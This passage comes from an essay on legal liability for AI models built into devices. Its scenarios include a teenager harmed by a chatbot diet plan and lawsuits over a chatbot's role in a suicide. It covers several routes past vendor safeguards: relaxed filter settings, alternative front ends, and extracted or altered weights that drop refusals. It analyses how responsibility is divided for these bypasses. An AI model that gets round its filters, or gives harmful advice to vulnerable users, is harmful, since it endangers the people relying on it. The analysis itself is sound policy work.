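Here the program uses the vendor's public interface, and neither the model's refusals nor the filters stop the diet plan. The use was foreseeable because vendors invite developers to build on these models and teenagers use computers. The vendor also still controls the model and the filters through updates, so it can't blame a change made after the sale.

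Whether the product is defective is a much harder question. The maker of a filter that stops 97% of harmful requests knows that it misses the other 3%, but people may be entitled to expect only a reasonable filter, not a perfect one. The claimant can point out that a court must consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so, which is the rule for smoke alarms. That rule would fit the filter well if a court examined it separately, but the vendor will reply that the product it sold is a computer, whose purpose is not to prevent damage.

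The vendor's other argument is that the volunteer was at fault for adding no age check or safety instructions. If only the volunteer's program was defective, this argument should succeed, because a vendor that offers a public interface doesn't thereby consent to every program that connects to it. If the vendor's product was defective too, the volunteer's omissions don't reduce what the vendor owes. A parent who failed to supervise would seem to be a third party, as the volunteer is. The teenager's own fault could reduce the award, and national courts will differ on how much fault to find in a 15-year-old who believed a computer's output.

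A finding that one copy of a built-in model is defective could extend to every other copy. Courts may treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, and all copies of a given model have the same weights. If the vendor tightens its filters soon after an accident, that improvement doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

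#### With the filters relaxed

Now the volunteer has switched on a setting that the vendor documents for summarising and rewording existing text, and that setting lets the diet plan through. The change probably isn't a substantial modification, because the vendor designed the setting and must have foreseen its use. The volunteer also doesn't supply the program commercially, so the vendor remains the only manufacturer.

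The vendor will rely on its instructions, which a court must consider. They limited the setting to certain tasks, and running a chat program isn't one of them. The claimant will answer that the vendor let any program request the setting without a check, and could easily predict that chat tools would use it to avoid false alarms. Tools like apfel already offer it. A vendor that keeps the normal filters on for some kinds of output, as Apple does, has also shown that it could have restricted the setting further.

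The claim against the vendor may therefore be stronger here than with the filters active, even though the vendor did less and the volunteer did more. Nobody knows how to eliminate errors entirely, but leaving the switch unguarded is a design choice. It would help the vendor considerably if the setting were hard to reach from a general-purpose program, or if the operating system ignored it on a child's account.

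#### With detached weights

If the program carries its own copy of the weights, the result depends on how the volunteer got them.

If the vendor had published the weights, as Microsoft did with Aion Instruct, the open-source exclusion would protect it only if it released them outside a commercial activity. The Directive's recitals treat publication in an open repository as non-commercial unless it happens in the course of business. A company that gives away a model to attract developers to its paid platform is arguably doing business, and supply can be commercial even when it is free. The Directive may also not apply if a file of weights is just information rather than software. If it does apply, the vendor is at most the maker of a component, and it is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product, for example because the volunteer ignored its advice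 to add filters.

Suppose instead that someone had extracted protected weights from a device. A manufacturer isn't liable for a product if it proves that it never put that product on the market, and the vendor never put the bare weights on the market. The claimant could argue that the computer was defective because its security allowed the weights to be extracted. Poor security can be a defect, and a thief's involvement wouldn't reduce the vendor's liability for it. But the defect would have to have caused the injury, and it is hard to argue that weak security on one person's laptop caused another person's illness.

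A leak of this kind might trigger a different duty under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A flaw that exposes protected files fits the description of a vulnerability fairly well, but a prompt that fools a content filter probably doesn't, at least if regulators share Chromium's view that such filters aren't a security boundary.

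| Version of the case | Claim against the vendor under the Directive | Least certain point |
|---|---|---|
| Filters active | Possible | Whether a filter's known error rate is a defect |
| Filters relaxed | Possible, perhaps stronger | Whether instructions are enough when any program can use the setting |
| Detached weights, published by the vendor | Doubtful | Whether a free release is a commercial activity |
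| Detached weights, extracted by someone | Unlikely | Whether the security flaw caused the injury |

If the volunteer charged two euros for the program or sold its users' data, the volunteer would be a manufacturer and, like the vendor, liable without fault. The family could then recover full compensation from either of them. In the two detached versions, the family may have nobody to recover from. Member states may set up compensation schemes for victims in that position, but the Directive doesn't require them to.

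#### Proving what the model wrote

The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that an injury occurred and that the defect caused it. This is difficult when the vendor keeps no record of prompts and answers, and the same question may produce a harmless reply the next day. The best evidence may be the chat history on the teenager's computer.

The Directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results for the filters, and must presume a defect if the vendor refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The recitals mention claims that would require explaining how an AI system works internally. The vendor may rebut these presumptions. In member states that allow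 the defence, it can also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but a company that publishes warnings about its filters' limits will struggle to prove this about those limits.

### The duty to open Android to rivals

A vendor worried about liability might want to let fewer programs use its model, but the Digital Markets Act limits how far it can go if it is a "gatekeeper", a very large platform that the European Commission has designated. Article 6(7) requires gatekeepers to give other developers free and effective access to the operating-system features that the gatekeepers' own services use.

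On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified what this means for AI on Android. The decision is binding but carries no fine, because it clarifies a duty and doesn't punish a breach, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). It covers 11 features, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes one by one. Most concern assistants, such as waking one by voice or letting it act inside other apps. Three bear directly on built-in models:

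- Other companies' AI services must get access to Gemini Nano on equal terms with Google's own services, for example in speed.
- They may install their own on-device models under the same hardware conditions as Google's, and share them with other apps.
- They must get the same access as Google's apps to running in the background.

Google has to comply in Android 18, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. (One voice feature has an extra year.)

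The second of these could matter more for safety than access to Gemini Nano itself. An Android phone may soon have several shared models from different companies, each with its own filters or none, and an app's users could not easily tell which one had answered. The third may weaken an existing protection, since Google's interface accepts requests only from the app in the foreground. If Google's own services can call the model from the background, rivals will presumably demand the same access, and malware could benefit from any rule loose enough to satisfy them.

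#### What Google may still restrict

Article 6(7) lets a gatekeeper take measures to protect the integrity of its system if they are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and it can justify them. For five of the 11 features, including automating other apps' screens and reading their stored data, the Commission went further and let Google admit only services that meet certain privacy, security and integrity standards. Google must publish final terms by 1 May 2027 and decide each application within four weeks.

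Google can now require a rival to prove that it has hardened its assistant against certain risks, and can suspend it on consistent evidence of serious harm to users. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the Google decision, finds this hard to reconcile with the Commission's March 2025 decision on how Apple must open iOS to connected devices. There, the Commission insisted that a gatekeeper can't have discretion over who benefits, read "integrity" narrowly, and pointed out that the legislators had considered and rejected security and data protection as grounds for restrictions. The analysis suggests that the Commission may see AI agents as more dangerous than headphones and watches, which seems a fair reason for different treatment.

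On-device models aren't among the five restricted features, so Google can't require rivals to pass a certification before they call Gemini Nano, charge them for access, or add needlessly cumbersome settings. The simplest way for Google to keep its content filters on rivals' requests is to apply the same filters to its own services. The law would almost certainly allow this, because equal access to a filtered model is still equal access. If Google exempted one of its own features, a rival could claim the same exemption, and Google would have to defend the filter as an integrity measure. That would be difficult under the narrow reading in the Apple decision, because a filter that withholds a dangerous diet plan protects the user, not the operating system.

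Google opposed the decision, warning that giving outside apps such deep permissions would bypass safety guardrails and risk a security catastrophe (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). The warning is more convincing for screen automation, where a malicious assistant could operate someone's banking app, than for Gemini Nano, which other developers can already use. On 28 September, Alphabet asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision in whole or in part, according to Digital Policy Alert. Filing a case doesn't suspend a decision, so the deadlines stand unless the court orders otherwise.

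The decision applies only to Android, so it doesn't cover the copy of Gemini Nano in Chrome on a laptop. It also doesn't bind Apple or Microsoft, though both have designated operating systems and can read it as a hint of what the Commission would expect from them.

### Product liability in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law made by judges. Unlike the Directive, many states require a person who claims that a product's design is defective to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For a built-in model, the alternative design might be a stricter filter or a setting that chat programs can't switch off, and the claimant would need evidence that it works without ruining the product.

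American courts have also been reluctant to treat words as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who became severely ill after relying on a published guide to wild mushrooms. Chatbot makers can argue that their models' answers aren't products either, and that the First Amendment protects those answers as speech.

A mother sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a Florida judge let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. The judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also let the mother pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component. The ruling only allowed the lawsuit to continue and did not find the companies liable.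 They agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case never reached a verdict.

Under that reasoning, the 15-year-old with the diet plan would have a stronger claim about the filters than about the advice. Letting any chat program switch off the vendor's protections is a design problem, while a complaint that the model recommended a dangerous diet sounds much more like the mushroom book case. The component theory would be harder to use here than it was against Google, because Google had a business relationship with Character.AI and this vendor may never have heard of the volunteer. As in Europe, the volunteer would probably escape strict liability, which normally applies only to people in the business of supplying products.

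The vendor could also owe less under American law, because many states divide damages according to fault. A jury might assign part of the blame to the volunteer and make the vendor pay only its share, whereas under the Directive the vendor would owe the whole amount. However, American juries can award punitive damages, which the Directive doesn't provide for.

State laws on frontier AI don't cover the built-in models. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A model with 20 billion weights would need over 800 trillion training tokens to qualify. Google and Microsoft may have duties under such laws for their largest models, but those duties concern catastrophes that kill or injure dozens of people or cause a billion dollars of damage, not harm that puts a single teenager in hospital.

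Another Californian law, SB 243, could come closer to applying. In force since January 2026, it regulates companion chatbots, which respond like a person and can sustain a relationship with the user. Operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide and remind users they know to be minors to take breaks, and people harmed by a violation can sue. These duties fall on whoever offers the chatbot, not on the model's maker. A plain chat box probably isn't a companion chatbot, but a front end that gives the same built-in model a name, a personality and a memory of past conversations might be. Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far* describes further proposals for AI safeguards over the summer and early autumn of 2026.

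## How responsibility should be divided

The law mostly decides who pays after an injury, and it leaves some victims with nobody to claim from. Responsibility also includes who should take which precautions to prevent injuries. There are three main positions on how to divide this between the vendor and everyone else: the vendor answers only for the interface it supports, the vendor answers for every use it could foresee, or each party answers for what it controls.

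### The vendor answers only for its supported interface

1. A vendor can test a model only with the software it supplies, so it can vouch for the model only there.
2. Anyone who uses the model in another way has chosen to give up that software's protections.
3. People who knowingly give up a protection take over responsibility for the harm it would have prevented.

If all three premises hold, the vendor owes nothing for harm that follows a bypass.

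OpenAI has made a similar argument in court, though about a cloud chatbot. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued the company over his suicide. Futurism reports that OpenAI's lawyers attributed the harm to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, they also argued that the chatbot had pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had deliberately worked around its filters. Contracts can provide a basis for such a defence. OpenAI's terms for education customers, for example, forbid them to bypass protective measures.

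The family replies that OpenAI released the model despite concerns about its flattery and safety. If they are right, the fault was already in the supported product, and working around the filters doesn't excuse it. The third premise also assumes that the person who gave up a protection was fit to make that decision, which is hard to believe of a suicidal teenager.

A more basic problem with the second premise is that, with built-in models, the person who chooses the route often isn't the person who gets hurt. If the developer of a chat tool turns on a relaxed filter setting, the tool's users see only a chat box and haven't knowingly given up anything. The argument does move some responsibility to the developer, but the vendor may still bear some.

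The vendor also decides what counts as supported. If responsibility followed support, Apple would have become responsible for command-line use in September, when it released its own equivalent of apfel. A vendor could also avoid responsibility by declaring more uses unsupported, without making anyone safer.

Still, the first premise is mostly true. No company can test its model with every program someone might write, and it would be unfair to blame Apple if an outside developer told an app's users to trust the model's medical advice.

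### The vendor answers for every foreseeable use

The opposite position holds the vendor responsible, on the principle that a company that creates a foreseeable risk for its own gain should answer for the harm. The vendor trained the model, or had it trained, and knows more about it than anyone else. It put the model on devices whose owners mostly hadn't asked for it, and the model helps it sell phones and attract developers. It can also foresee that other software will use the model in ways it didn't plan, since people released an alternative front end for Apple's model in the same month that Apple opened its framework.

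There is also a practical reason for this. An injured person can find Apple or Google, and either can afford to pay, whereas the author of a free tool may be anonymous and have no money.

Microsoft accepts much of the reasoning in its transparency note for Phi Silica. Under the heading "Broader Reach, Broader Responsibility", it acknowledges that offering the model on ordinary PCs makes harmful use statistically more likely. But it assigns most of the duties in the note to app developers, who should test for misuse, configure the filters, and be able to switch the model off quickly in their app if something goes wrong.

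"Foreseeable" could mean that a vendor can predict some misuse, or that it can predict which person will commit it. Gemini Nano is on more than 140 million devices. If one owner in a million misused it each year (an invented rate), Google could expect about 140 cases a year but couldn't name anyone involved. OpenAI relies on a similar distinction in a Florida case, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A cloud provider at least handles the conversation on its own computers, whereas the vendor of an offline model that keeps no records will never know what any particular person is planning.

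A better reading is that a vendor that foresees 140 cases must take reasonable precautions to reduce that number, and has met its responsibility if it does. This is more useful than a rule based on foreseeing the total, which would make the vendor responsible for practically everything, or one based on foreseeing the individual case, which would make it responsible for practically nothing.

Holding the vendor responsible for every case would also have bad side effects. The vendor would have a strong reason to record what people type, or to replace the open interface with a few fixed buttons. The developer of a tool that weakens the filters would have less reason to be careful, because the vendor would be held responsible instead.

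### Each party answers for what it controls

The third position divides responsibility by asking who could have done something about the harm:

1. Several parties make choices that affect whether harm happens. The vendor trains the model and sets the filters, an app developer decides who the app is for and what it may ask the model, a tool author decides which settings to expose, and the user decides what to ask and whether to act on the answer.
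2. Each party can prevent harm only through its own choices.
3. A party should answer for harm that it could have prevented at a reasonable cost.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi similarly favoured putting the cost of an accident on whoever could avoid it most cheaply.

Apple takes roughly this position in public. In Apple's talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), the safety engineer told developers that the framework only gets them started and that "you are still responsible for the experience in your app". This is more reasonable than it can sound out of context. One of the talk's examples is an app that invents bagel flavours, some of which might contain nuts. Apple's filters have no information about whether the person reading the recipe has a nut allergy, but the developer can have the app ask. The engineer also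 suggested offering a list of ready-made prompts, which gives the developer complete control over what reaches the model.

The same engineer had told developers that Apple's guardrails meant they didn't "have to worry about the worst". Together, the two statements imply that Apple deals with content that would be harmful in any app, and developers deal with content that is harmful in their particular app. That division is sensible, but Apple's developer agreement doesn't follow it. Developers' duty to maintain "reasonable guardrails" covers all of Apple's acceptable use requirements, so on paper they are responsible for the worst content too.

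In its platform card for Phi Silica, Microsoft calls responsible AI "a shared commitment between Microsoft and its customers." It advises companies that deploy the model to test it on the prompts they expect and to warn people about known failures, and it advises users to check the answers and not rely on them too much.

One problem with holding each party responsible only for its own part is that the vendor largely decides how much the others control. If any program can request a relaxed safety setting, both the developer who requests it and the vendor that allows it without conditions have made a choice. A party's control therefore has to include what it makes easy for others to do.

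The other is that responsibility can be lost as it passes from one party to the next. The vendor assumes that the developer has added safety instructions, the developer assumes that the vendor's filters are enough, and the user assumes that somebody has checked. A party that wants to pass on a precaution should have to tell the next party clearly, and it should keep whatever responsibility the next party can't reasonably take on, which is most of it if that party is a child. With these two amendments, the control position seems the best of the three, because it gives each party a reason to take the precautions it can.

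### The four kinds of bypass

The table gives the party that each position would hold responsible for harm in the four kinds of bypass.

| Case | Supported interface only | Every foreseeable use | What each party controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative front end | The vendor, if it permits the tool | The vendor | The vendor for the filters; the tool author for instructions and connected tools; the user for actions they approve |
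| Relaxed filter setting | The vendor, but only for the documented tasks | The vendor | The vendor for how freely it offers the setting; the developer for choosing it |
| Detached weights | Whoever runs them | The vendor | The vendor for what the model learned and for any decision to publish it; whoever runs the weights for adding filters |
| Altered weights | Whoever altered them | The vendor, unless the alteration was unforeseeable | Whoever altered them for the change; the vendor for what the model already knew |

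Alternative front ends show why it helps to look at the particular harm. If one lets the model run commands and a command deletes the wrong folder, there was no harmful content for the vendor's filters to catch. The tool's author chose to let a small, unreliable model write commands, and the user approved this one, so they bear most of the responsibility. If the same tool passes on an answer that encourages self-harm, the vendor bears much more responsibility, because its filters should have caught it.

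It is unclear how the supported-interface position applies to alternative front ends when the vendor hasn't said what it permits. One developer tried to stay within the rules by asking Apple, in *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, but got no public answer in the thread. A vendor that leaves such a question open can't fairly complain later that the developer left the supported interface.

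When a tool runs as a server with a relaxed setting, its author could take the simple precaution of having the server report that setting to each program that connects.

Responsibility for detached weights depends partly on whether the vendor published them. Microsoft published Aion Instruct's weights and should answer for that decision, including how the model behaves with no filter. If someone extracts protected weights from a device, the vendor is still responsible for how it trained the model and for reasonable security, but the person who extracts and distributes the weights has deliberately created the new risk. The vendor would be responsible for all of this only under the foreseeable-use position.

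Responsibility seems easiest to assign when a model's weights have been altered, because one party made the change. Someone who removes refusals on purpose should answer for doing so. Holding a company solely responsible is less fair when its house-style adapter weakens refusals by accident. The company should have tested the result, but the vendor could have helped with very little effort by publishing the original model's refusal rate.

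### Chrome's 4 GB download

A dispute about Chrome in May 2026 concerned how the model got onto the device, a question none of the four cases raises. It began when Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist, complained in That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* that Chrome had stored Gemini Nano on his Mac without asking.

Hanff had unusually good evidence. He had created a new Chrome profile for a check of 100 websites, in which a program opened each page and waited five minutes. Nobody touched the keyboard or mouse. The operating system's record of file changes, which Chrome can't edit, showed that the model was installed in under 15 minutes the day after he created the profile. Hanff also cited reports from Windows users that Chrome downloaded the model again whenever they deleted it.

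Google replied in Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* that the model supports scam detection and developers' features without sending people's data to the cloud. In February, Google had begun rolling out a switch in Chrome's settings that removes the model and prevents further downloads, though Android Authority noted that month that not everybody had it. Engadget's reporter deleted the model by hand and saw it return within minutes, but pointed out that Hanff had apparently missed the switch.

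Hanff objected in a second post on That Privacy Guy that the law requires people to opt in, and that the switch had appeared only after Chrome had stored the model. He relies mainly on the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the person explicitly requested. This is Hanff's own legal analysis. Google could argue about what counts as necessary for a browser that warns people about scams, but his factual point that the model came before the switch is harder to answer.

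Google's guide for developers says the model downloads "on demand", but a website normally makes the request. On a new profile with scam detection active, a page can sometimes trigger the download just by checking whether the model is available. Google also told Ars Technica, in a report copied to the forum thread *Chrome browser installs 4GB AI model w/o consent?*, that whether the browser downloads the model depends partly on the computer's hardware and on account features. Any of these might explain how Hanff's unattended browser got the model, and none of them involves asking the computer's owner.

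According to Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (2026), Google has since revised a help page, which now says that deleting the files by hand won't stop new downloads but using the switch will. Chrome downloads the model only if about 20 GB of storage is free and the connection is unmetered. The second condition addresses one of Hanff's complaints, that 4 GB could use up a month's data on a capped plan.

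Hanff also noticed that the prominent "AI Mode" button in Chrome's address bar sends queries to Google's servers instead of using the local model. Someone who has heard that Chrome now includes an on-device model could easily assume that these queries stay on their computer. This seems a more serious failure to inform people than the missing storage notice, because it affects what they decide to type.

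### Does installing a model create special duties?

Hanff's complaint wouldn't make sense against an open-weight model like Gemma 4, because people choose to download it. They know they have it and have some idea what it is. A built-in model also reaches children and people who would never have looked for one, and any app on the device may be able to use it. These are good reasons to think that a vendor who installs a model by default owes people something that a publisher of weights doesn't. The vendor should tell people the model is there, let them refuse it, and keep its protections up to date for as long as the vendor manages the copy.

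Operating systems have always installed components such as spelling dictionaries without asking, and nobody expects them to ask. Scam detection helps most when it protects people who would never have thought of turning it on. Hanff's proposal that Chrome should wait to install the model until somebody first uses an AI feature therefore fits a writing assistant much better than a security check. A single clear notice with a button to remove the model would respect the owner without making protection depend on a decision that most people would rush.

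Installing a built-in model is probably no worse than publishing bare weights, since the built-in model also comes with filters. Publishing creates a different duty, which is to test the model before release, because a vendor can correct a built-in model later but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Microsoft has taken on both sets of duties with Aion Instruct, since it installs the model in Edge and also publishes it.

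Default installation matters even more where the person using the device doesn't control it. On 1 December 2026 several law firms and advocacy groups filed a class action for American students and parents, asking a Texas court to make Google disable the AI features in its education products (Tech Justice Law, *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting*). The case isn't about Gemini Nano in Chrome, but a pupil who uses a school's account has even less say than Hanff did. Under the control position, Google and the school would have a duty to offer a real choice.

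### The owner's freedom, and harm to others

Hanff's principle is that a device's owner has authority over what runs on it. He uses this principle to justify refusing a model, but it also supports people who want to use one in their own way. If Google shouldn't override an owner who doesn't want Gemini Nano, it is hard to see why Google should override an adult who wants to use the model from a script at home.

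The general case for this freedom is strong. People may write whatever they like in a word processor, and a language model on the same computer is another tool for producing text. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict a person's conduct only to prevent harm to others, and most private use of a small model harms nobody. The freedom also lets someone whose journal describes a violent crime get help with it despite an oversensitive filter, and lets researchers find flaws that the vendor missed.

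A vendor could answer that people who own a laptop only license the model on it. That may settle a contract dispute, but it doesn't show that ignoring the contract is dangerous.

The better objection is that the freedom doesn't cover what an owner does to other people, such as sending them a fraudulent email, whichever program wrote it, or giving them an app whose protections are weaker than they have reason to expect. The owner and the user may also be different people. In its transparency note, Microsoft points out that people may share the ordinary PCs that can now run Phi Silica, so a setting that one adult chooses may affect a child who uses the same computer.

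This suggests that responsibility should depend on whether someone uses a model or distributes it. An adult who relaxes the filters for private use mainly takes a personal risk. Someone who distributes a tool with relaxed filters makes that choice for strangers, and should have to tell them and keep children out where possible. Trying to stop private users would achieve little, because they can download an open model with no filter.

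### What vendors owe

If vendors are responsible for what they control, including what they make easy for others to do, then they have six duties. No vendor clearly meets all six.

| Duty | Apple | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish which protections are in the weights and which in the wrapper | In part | In part | Mainly the filters |
| Test with and without filters | Violation rate for its 2024 model only | Tested Gemma 4 unfiltered, but gave no rate | No public figures for Phi Silica |
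| Keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights | Excludes "unsafe material", with little detail | Not among the protections its engineers listed in 2024 | No detail for Phi Silica |
| Offer a documented relaxed setting | Yes, for plain text | None in its Android guide | Yes, with a minimum level |
| Accept flaw reports and fix the flaws | Takes reports from developers | Takes reports through Chrome's feedback button | Asks app developers to collect reports |
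| Let users remove the model | Not covered in its usage terms | Yes, in Chrome | Yes on ordinary PCs; Windows manages the model on Copilot+ PCs |

**Publishing where the protections are** is the easiest of these measures. A developer can't take on responsibility without knowing what the vendor has left undone, and a short list would show which protections a given route removes. The list needn't include any thresholds or blocked terms, which limits how much it could help attackers choose a target, and attackers can already learn from outside that a filter exists, as Simon did for Apple's. The vendor would have to update the list with each release, or it would mislead people.

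Testing the model without filters would measure how much it still refuses when other software bypasses the vendor's interface. The vendor can do this far more easily than anyone else because it doesn't have to get past its own filters. It should test the compressed version it ships, since compression can make a model refuse more or less. In its platform card, Microsoft mentions a review of how Phi Silica responds to harmful themes, but it hasn't released the results.

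Vendors have an understandable reason not to publish how often their models fail without the filter. A 20% failure rate, for example, could attract bad press and be used against the vendor in court, even if the complete product works well. Publishing the failure rate with the filter alongside it would help. A vendor could also start by giving the unfiltered rate to outside researchers, but app developers would then still have nothing to compare their adapters with.

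Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights gives the most protection against the two kinds of bypass where filters may be missing, but it is also the most expensive duty. The vendor has to filter the training data before pre-training, and may have to train a new model if it gets this wrong. The benefit is small for now because a phone-sized model knows little specialist science and people can download open models that know more, but the case for filtering gets stronger as built-in models grow. The next time vendors train a model from scratch, they should filter out narrow subjects like biological weapons, where filtering works and ordinary users lose almost nothing. Demanding this for every sensitive subject would be excessive.

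The argument for offering a relaxed filter setting is that a developer who can't summarise the news with the filters on will switch to a model without any, while the argument against it is that chat tools will use it too. Vendors could restrict the setting to approved developers, but this would shut out hobbyists and slow everybody down. Microsoft's approach of keeping a minimum level of filtering seems better, and age is a more useful condition than approval. Apple's developer agreement already describes an interface through which an app can request a user's declared age range. The operating system could use the same information to ignore a request for relaxed filters on a child's account.

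Accepting flaw reports matters more for built-in models than for cloud models because the vendor can't see the failures itself. Apple invites developers to report safety problems through its feedback system and promises continued updates. In the thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, an Apple engineer told a developer that the team responsible for the framework was investigating his report. Another developer in the thread had filed several reports and still considered the framework useless for a finished app. With a public list of known problems, both developers would at least have known what to expect.

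A vendor can reasonably give priority to reports of failures that affect many people or children, and leave screenshots of rude output until last. This would help with the argument against a formal reporting programme, which is that it would attract too many reports, many of them such screenshots. The vendor should also make an exception in its terms for good-faith research. Otherwise, a flat ban on bypassing protective measures, like the one in OpenAI's education terms, could deter the people most likely to find and report a serious flaw.

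Letting people remove the model respects the owner's choice, frees several gigabytes, and leaves malware with one less tool to misuse. According to Microsoft, people with ordinary PCs can remove Phi Silica in the Windows settings, but on Copilot+ PCs the system manages the model. It isn't obvious why buyers of the more expensive machines should have less choice, unless too many Windows features depend on the model there.

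Removing the model does reduce safety. Someone who turns off Chrome's model to save space also loses the scam detection that relies on it, and an app that finds no built-in model may send its text to a cloud service or bring its own model without filters. The browser could explain this next to the setting that turns the model off, and an app could ask before it sends text off the device. The objection that removal would break apps is weaker, because Chrome can already delete the model at any time, so apps have to handle its absence.
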